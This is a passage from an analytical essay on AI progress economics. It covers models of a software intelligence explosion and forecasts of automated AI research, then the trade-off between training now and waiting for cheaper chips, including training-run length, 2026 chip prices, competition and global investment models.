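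The distance to the limits is even less certain. A person's lifetime of learning takes very roughly 10²⁴ operations, and Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher will take 10²⁸. That leaves four powers of ten before machines learn as efficiently as people, or two to six with a margin for error. They also estimate how far human learning falls short of the best possible. Better teaching material might improve it 3- to 300-fold, for instance, and escaping the brain's physical constraints 3- to 100-fold. The largest estimate, up to 100,000-fold, comes from applying to the brain a rule for how much training text a language model of a given size should have. Their guesses multiply to between 4 and 14 powers of ten, and they cut the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. The largest improvement in training efficiency that Epoch AI has recorded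 was two powers of ten, over three years.

Davidson and Houlden list "garbage in, garbage out" among their model's limitations and have little confidence in its exact numbers. They still stand by the rougher conclusion that a threefold pace over a year is quite likely and a tenfold pace possible, while a thirtyfold pace would take a major change of paradigm. This conclusion depends on σ being 1. With a lower σ, progress could stall long before software reaches its limits.

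### Adding chip research and money

The simulation leaves out two other feedback loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which it earns money that pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, includes both. In its model, a discovery in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output finances more research everywhere. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simulation that follows past trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other sectors leads to singular growth within six years.

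Five per cent sounds too little to matter, but the strengths of the loops add up. Take a simple version of the growth model with σ at 1, in which AI does all the software research and a share f of the chip research. Progress speeds up by itself if:

r for software + f × r for chips > 1

If r for software is 0.8, the software loop would fade on its own. With Davidson's high estimate of 7 for computer hardware and f at 5 per cent, the total is 0.8 + 0.35 = 1.15, and progress accelerates. If r for hardware is 3 instead, the total is 0.95 and progress fades. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the working paper, but they show how much the effect of a small automated share can depend on the returns outside software.

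The six-year result depends on several assumptions. It assumes that AI does all the software research, so it is not a forecast of what will happen six years from today. Some tasks in the other sectors will resist automation, and Davidson and colleagues find that an explosion can still happen only if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. Companies also have to keep putting the extra output into research. Chip factories are unlikely to meet Ord's condition on generation times, so growth would probably not literally reach infinity, though the simulation could still be a fair guide to the years before that point.

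The model is also open to Ho and Whitfill's objection about unlimited parallel work, which Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* develops. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, even if there were few separate tasks for them to do. The essay calls this implausible but still concludes that automated research will probably produce an explosion.

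### When people expect automation, and what they expect from it

Both models start from automated research, and neither predicts when it will arrive. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 60 per cent chance that a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, and 30 per cent for 2027. His evidence is a set of public benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, where an AI agent reruns the experiments in a scientific paper, the best score rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, where agents improve small language models, the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent in the spring of 2026, compared with 51 per cent for versions that human experts built.

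Clark shares Anthropic's view that most AI research is patient engineering. He hesitated to forecast full automation by 2027 because some of the research needs original ideas, and by May 2026 he had not yet seen models produce ideas that transformed a field. The proofs of autumn 2026 weaken this reservation, at least for mathematics. If full automation has not come by the end of 2028, he would conclude that today's methods have a fundamental flaw and that people will have to find the fix.

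In September 2026 Clark joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others in the warning by Chan and colleagues. They cite Anthropic's report that in August AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. They say that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously", but they give no probability for an explosion and call the evidence mixed. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) reports that they want governments to be able to pause or slow the work, because once an explosion starts "the window for action may close".

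The signatures matter, but the warning is not independent confirmation of the models, because Davidson and the economist Anton Korinek helped write it. Korinek also co-wrote the working paper and is affiliated with Anthropic.

Researchers who did not sign anything are more divided. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people, out of 182 invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But in 16 interviews people doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven mentioned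 computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Some sceptics pointed out that companies have to impress investors, and an academic admitted that raising the subject at a university could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

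The sample cannot show how common these views are. Ten of the 25 interviewees were found through personal recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme, which probably raised the share who worry. Field alone sorted the answers into themes, and Claude classified people's positions for the charts. The interviews ended just before the acceleration that METR dates from October 2025.

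In a pilot survey that summer, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Eight experts in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20 per cent. Ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in general forecasting contests, gave 8 per cent. When asked to suppose that AI had surpassed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their figure to 18 per cent and the experts raised theirs only to 20.5.

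These numbers are far below Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent chance of a threefold pace, but that estimate assumes full automation, while the survey's participants also had to consider that it might not arrive in time. Someone who gave full automation a one-in-three chance by the deadline, and expected no such speed-up without it, could hold both views. The medians are fragile in any case, because the 18 participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

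### Why institutions may set the pace

Superforecasters and experts in the pilot survey disagreed much more about how an acceleration would affect the world. For events such as global energy use doubling or halving within one year, the superforecasters' median estimates were all below 0.5 per cent, while the experts' were all above 18 per cent. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration.

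Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer the most developed reason to expect slower effects. They call AI a transformative technology, expect it to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the speed of technical progress will. They chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way, and want to rank high on both themselves. They argue that many AI chief executives rank high only on the first, for example when predicting a century's progress within a few years.

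Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) reports that where mistakes are dangerous, organisations mostly still use simple statistical formulas with a few hand-picked variables, decades after better methods appeared. A major reason is safety, because the more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee how it will behave in every situation. The software company Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

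Delays like these limit what faster research can achieve. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight to test and approve. An AI that designed it in an afternoon would cut the total from ten years to eight. Clark also expects drug trials to hold AI back, and Chan and colleagues concede that experiments, supply chains and regulation could keep even superhuman systems from speeding up technology much.

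The argument is weaker against the software loop, which does not have to wait for hospitals or regulators, so AI could advance quickly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Clark also imagines companies that are run entirely by AI and trade mostly with one another. They would not have to wait for human managers to change their habits, but they would still have to deal with human customers, courts and safety inspectors.

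Slow institutions may also make an explosion more dangerous. Chan and colleagues compare a virus, which spreads by itself, with a vaccine, which people have to manufacture and give to one patient at a time. AI could speed up the design of both. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the risks are serious and call for "a broad portfolio of defenses", with much more effort on society's ability to withstand harm. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. Their new research organisation, STABL, is to gather evidence on recursive self-improvement, how fast AI spreads and what slows it down.

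### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet score the forecasts of an explosion, since METR's question runs until 2029 and Clark's until the end of 2028. Most of the forecasts that people have checked are about benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey predictions with what happened that year. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The two groups often agree about next year's test scores and disagree about whether high scores lead to automated research and a transformed economy, so a good record on benchmarks is a poor guide to who is right about an explosion.

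One forecast about the speed of research itself has come due. Greenblatt's for 2026 was too low, judging by METR's estimate for Anthropic.

Superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than experts do. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported forecasts for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

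## When does it pay to scale now instead of waiting for cheaper hardware?

Chips and training methods improve every year, so a company that trains a model today pays far more than it would next year for a model of the same ability. Waiting saves money, but the company loses whatever it could have earned or learned in the meantime. Five astronomers at the University of Arizona solved the simplest version of this problem in 1999, but AI companies face a harder version because their rivals may not wait.

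### The waiting rule

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), imagined a scientist with a fixed budget and one long calculation to run. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Suppose the calculation would take N months on a computer bought today, and the scientist waits s months before buying one. The time until the result is then:

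time to result = s + N · 2^(−s/18)

Each month of waiting makes the next computer about 3.9 per cent faster. If the calculation would take 60 months, a month's wait saves 2.3 months of computing, so waiting pays. If it would take 20 months, a month's wait saves only 0.8 months. The break-even length is 18 / ln 2, or 26 months. In general, if speed per dollar doubles every d months:

critical length = d / ln 2

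A calculation shorter than the critical length of 26 months finishes soonest if it starts at once. A longer one should start once a new computer could finish it in 26 months. A five-year calculation should therefore start after 26 × ln(60/26) months, or about 1.8 years.

| Length on today's computer | Best wait | Time to result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | none | 2 years |
| 5 years | 1.8 years | 4 years |
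| 10 years | 3.3 years | 5.5 years |
| 100 years | 8.3 years | 10.5 years |

Gottbrath and colleagues wrote that someone with a 40-month calculation could wait two years, buy a new computer and finish at the same time as someone who had started immediately.

The rule depends on computers continuing to improve. *Simulations* (2012), which gives the same rule, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will eventually fail. The rule also leaves out the shorter calculations that a computer bought today could do while the scientist waits.

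### The longest sensible training run

An AI company can choose how large a model to train, so it has no fixed calculation to finish. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, therefore turned the problem round and calculated how a company with a budget B can get the most compute by a deadline T. If the company buys its chips at time S, and performance per dollar grows at a rate g, then:

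compute by the deadline = B · H₀ · e^(gS) · (T − S)

H₀ is today's performance per dollar. Starting later gives the company better chips but less time to use them. These effects balance when the run lasts 1/g, which is another form of the waiting rule's critical length.

In 2022 chips were improving by about 28 per cent a year (continuously compounded), so the best run lasted 3.6 years. But training methods also improve, and a company largely fixes its method when a run starts. The growth rates add up, so the best run gets shorter. Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with algorithms improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold:

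1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

Given the uncertainty in both trends, the limit is between 6 and 14 months. It depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. If chips improve 1.35-fold a year, the limit is 40 months with no algorithmic progress, 17 months if algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, and under five months if they improve tenfold a year.

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a student project mentored by Epoch AI staff, compared the theory with 95 training runs. The longest lasted six months, within all but the strictest of the limits that Sevilla and colleagues proposed. But developers did not seem to choose the length of their runs this way. On average, they used chips that had come out two and a half years earlier and gave about half as much computing per dollar as the best available. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, said that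 they and other researchers thought little about delaying a run to get better hardware.

Sevilla replied that the formula still gives a good upper limit. In practice, he said, developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late. They also have little reason to aim for the exact optimum, because a three-month run gets two thirds as much effective compute as the best possible run under the formula.

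The formula also assumes that chips are worthless once the run is over. A company that can rent chips, or use its own for something else afterwards, should wait longer and train for a shorter time on more of them. It can't leave all the training until just before the deadline, because the work can't be divided efficiently among the enormous number of chips it would then need to rent.

### What a year's lead has to earn

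Time is only part of the cost. Suppose training a model of a certain ability costs C today, and that this cost falls by a factor f every year. A company that waits a year pays C/f, so training now makes financial sense only if:

earnings from a year's lead > C × (1 − 1/f)

If algorithms improve threefold in a year and chips improve 1.35-fold, training the same model becomes about 4 times cheaper. Waiting a year would then save about three quarters of the model's cost, so scaling now pays only if the year's lead earns more than that.

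| What improves | f | Share of the cost that a year's lead must earn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only, 1.35-fold | 1.35 | 26% |
| Algorithms only, 3-fold | 3 | 67% |
| Both | 4 | 75% |
| Both, with algorithms 10-fold | 13.5 | 93% |

If a year's lead earns more than the model costs, waiting never pays, however fast costs fall. Otherwise, the inequality also shows how long to wait. Suppose a model costs $10 billion and each year's lead is worth $1 billion. Waiting saves $7.5 billion in the first year and $1.9 billion in the second. After two years the model costs $625 million, and waiting another year would save only $470 million, so the company should train it then.

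The inequality applies to training a model, not to buying chips early. Chips bought this year can run next year's methods, and their owner can rent them out or sell them. A finished model keeps the methods its developer used to train it, so it loses value once a rival can train an equally good one for a quarter of the price.

### Chip prices in 2026

Until recently, waiting reliably bought better hardware. Epoch AI calculates that performance per inflation-adjusted dollar rose by about 49 per cent a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Over a longer period the price of computing fell by about 30 per cent a year, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

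Then demand for AI agents outgrew the supply of chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A company that wanted 10,000 of them for a year and waited those five months would have paid $206 million instead of $149 million. It might not have found them, because chips for rent without a long contract had sold out.

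Memory also became expensive. In August Nvidia told large customers that servers shipping in early 2027 would cost over 15 per cent more as a result, according to press reports collected by Narahari (2026) in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027*. The increase covers current models as well as new ones, so a customer who waits for prices to fall may pay more for the same machine.

Old chips kept their value too. Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a report on Nvidia's November earnings call, quotes the company as saying that customers were renewing long leases on its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price. Nvidia was already shipping its newest chips in volume at the time. However, Nvidia benefits if buyers believe chips hold their value, and "up to" describes the best case. The market may have been turning again by the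 end of November, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus.

These price rises weaken the case for waiting but do not remove it. If the cost of renting a chip rose by 38 per cent over a year while algorithms improved threefold, f would be 3 / 1.38, or 2.2. To justify training now, a year's lead would still have to earn 54 per cent of the model's cost. Better algorithms remain a reason to delay a training run, but in 2026 anyone who needed chips did better to get them early.

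### Does a lead earn that much?

Whether it pays to scale now depends on whether the calculation includes revenue lost by waiting as well as the cost of training. If the cost of a $500 million final training run falls by a factor of 4 in a year (f = 4), waiting a year saves $375 million. Anthropic's annualised revenue was just under $9 billion in November 2025, so the saving would have equalled about 15 days of its sales. A company that fell a year behind would probably lose far more.

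Waiting saves much more if the saving covers all of a company's research compute. On a bill of $5 billion, like OpenAI's in 2024, starting a year later would save $3.75 billion, or 42 per cent of $9 billion in revenue. Companies also pay to run their models for customers, so their profit from a lead is much smaller than the revenue. By this measure, the decision to scale early is much less clear-cut.

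Competitors shorten the time a company can profit from a better model. The price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier abilities reach models that run on consumer hardware within a year. If a better model would bring in an extra $2 billion a year but competitors match it after six months, the lead earns only $1 billion. With f at 4, the company should pay no more than $1.3 billion for the model.

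On the other hand, the revenue at stake is growing quickly. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. This is at least as fast as the leading companies' spending on compute. Much of the recent growth came from Anthropic, which was also taking customers from OpenAI, and Todd doubts that the fastest rates can last.

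### The case for waiting

Waiting also helps when nobody knows what a larger model will be able to do, because a company may learn enough to avoid a bad investment. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and has a 40 per cent chance of earning $30 billion and a 60 per cent chance of earning nothing. Building it now brings an average profit of $2 billion. If the company could learn the outcome by waiting a year, it would build only in the good case, for an average profit of $8 billion. Waiting would be better unless the delay cut the $30 billion in earnings to less than $15 billion.

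Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* uses a similar argument to explain why investors do not buy as much compute as they can. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre cost nearly $10 billion. Buying a thousand times as much compute would cost at least a thousand times more, so overestimating the returns would be ruinous.

Nvidia's plans also make waiting less risky. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the company expects to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and another generation, Feynman, in 2028. A buyer therefore knows roughly when better chips will arrive, though not what they will cost.

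### The case for scaling now

Few buyers are waiting. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, 110 per cent more than a year earlier. This shows that AI companies and their investors expect early spending to pay off, but not that they are right, because competition can push companies to spend even when all of them would be better off waiting.

For example, suppose two companies can train the same new model for $1 billion now or $250 million next year. During the first year the model brings in $1.2 billion, shared equally if both have it. A company that waits while its rival trains loses customers worth $300 million to the rival. The table shows what the first company gains or loses:

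| | Rival trains now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Company trains now | −$400 million | +$500 million |
| Company waits | −$550 million | −$250 million |

The company does better by training now, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both train now and each loses $150 million more than if both had waited, but their customers get the model a year earlier.

Early spending also brings in revenue, which pays for the next round of compute. A company that waits may save money on one model but be unable to raise enough for the next.

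Companies also learn by building. Sevilla and colleagues cite a Meta logbook in which engineers could not keep a cluster of 128 machines training for more than a day or two at a time because so many failures needed fixing by hand. Engineers have to solve such problems before a larger run can work. If the most valuable methods help only at scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, companies that never do large runs will also discover those methods later.

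A weakness of the waiting rule is that it depends on other people's spending. The astronomers could count on faster computers because others were paying for them. Nvidia can develop new chips every year because customers buy the current ones, and algorithms improve because companies spend billions on experiments. If every AI company waited, costs would fall much more slowly. So f is high partly because others don't wait, and a company that waits benefits from their spending.

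The most ambitious reason to scale now is the chance of being first to automate AI research, which could set off a software intelligence explosion. Suppose waiting would save a company $3.75 billion and a normal year's lead is worth $2 billion. If being first were worth $1 trillion, an extra 0.2 per cent chance of being first would cover the $1.75 billion difference. But this argument would justify almost any expense, because the company can assume any value for being first. The extra chance may also be close to zero if rivals respond by spending more.

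### Does delay store up chips?

Some people worry that delaying the training of more capable models would make AI more dangerous, because chips would accumulate during the delay. When training resumed, developers could use all of them at once, and AI capabilities would jump instead of rising in steps that people could study and adapt to.

Suppose developers stopped training larger models for two years, while the world's stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year and algorithms kept improving threefold a year. If developers then used the same share of the world's chips as before, the next model would have about 100 times the effective compute of the last one. Without the delay, effective compute would have grown about 225-fold, at the recent rates of fivefold a year for training compute and threefold for algorithms. So the delayed model would be less capable than the models people would otherwise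 have had by then, but it would be a much bigger step from the previous one, with no intermediate models to learn from.

Accumulated chips matter more if the new AI model can automate AI research. In the growth model with λ at 0.6, automated researchers would start out improving algorithms about four times as fast if they arrived when there were 11 times as many chips. The delay would also give people two more years to prepare, and nobody knows how to weigh that time against a faster start.

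Whether chips pile up during a delay depends on its cause. If companies put off buying hardware because they expect it to get cheaper, chipmakers sell less and build fewer factories, so fewer chips are available later. The worry that stockpiled chips will allow a sudden jump therefore applies mainly to a ban or pause on training that leaves chip production alone. Even then, chips would keep accumulating only while customers wanted more computing for existing models, and algorithms would probably improve more slowly without large training runs. Governments that wanted to avoid such a jump could limit the supply of chips as well as training.

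### How much should the world invest?

A company cares about its own lead, but which company is first matters little to society. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how much the whole world should spend on AI. In the model, spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI systems do a larger share of the tasks that people do. Their work raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

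In the *GATE* model, a planner divides the world's income between consumption and investment to maximise the total value of present and future consumption. The planner has a reason to wait, because chips get cheaper and building them too quickly adds costs, but still starts investing enormous sums long before AI earns much. According to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the best investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about 24 per cent of world output. Actual investment in AI chips and data centres was still below $1 trillion a year in late 2026.

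The number is so large because the world pays about $50 trillion a year for labour, so AI that could do all that work would be extremely valuable. If having such AI a year earlier were worth only a tenth of that sum, $5 trillion, the lead-time inequality with f at 4 would justify spending up to $6.7 trillion to gain that year. But this assumes that the money would bring full automation forward. GATE is built on the assumption that enough compute and better algorithms will eventually automate every task.

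Epoch AI does not recommend taking the model's figures literally, and has since called the $25 trillion result dubious. Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model more realistic by assuming that developers capture only part of the value of their research, and that investors doubt AI can automate more than 30 per cent of tasks. These changes reduced the initial investment to about 15 per cent of world output. They could not fully explain why real investors spend so much less, and say investors may see something important that the model leaves out.

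In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin doubt the part of GATE that converts compute into automation, an S-shaped curve they consider arbitrary. When Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings, the model's world economy still grew by 10 per cent in 2030. He thinks a useful model should allow for the possibility that nothing dramatic happens. He also points out that real companies racing each other duplicate training runs, which a single planner would never do, though he thinks correcting for this might delay the results by only about a year.

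Greenblatt argued that the model was too cautious. He said its treatment of software research amounts to ignoring superhuman AI, and that even its fastest scenarios were much slower than the one he thought most likely. Potlogea and Ho take comfort from having critics on both sides, but both sides could be right about different flaws, so having both doesn't show that the estimate in the middle is correct.

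The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, raised the objection most relevant to waiting. GATE includes the benefits of AI research that companies fail to capture, which are a reason to invest more than they do now. But it leaves out harms that companies do not pay for, such as political instability and accidents with weapons or biological agents. Golub therefore doubts that the world spends too little on AI research and thinks slowing it might be better for society.
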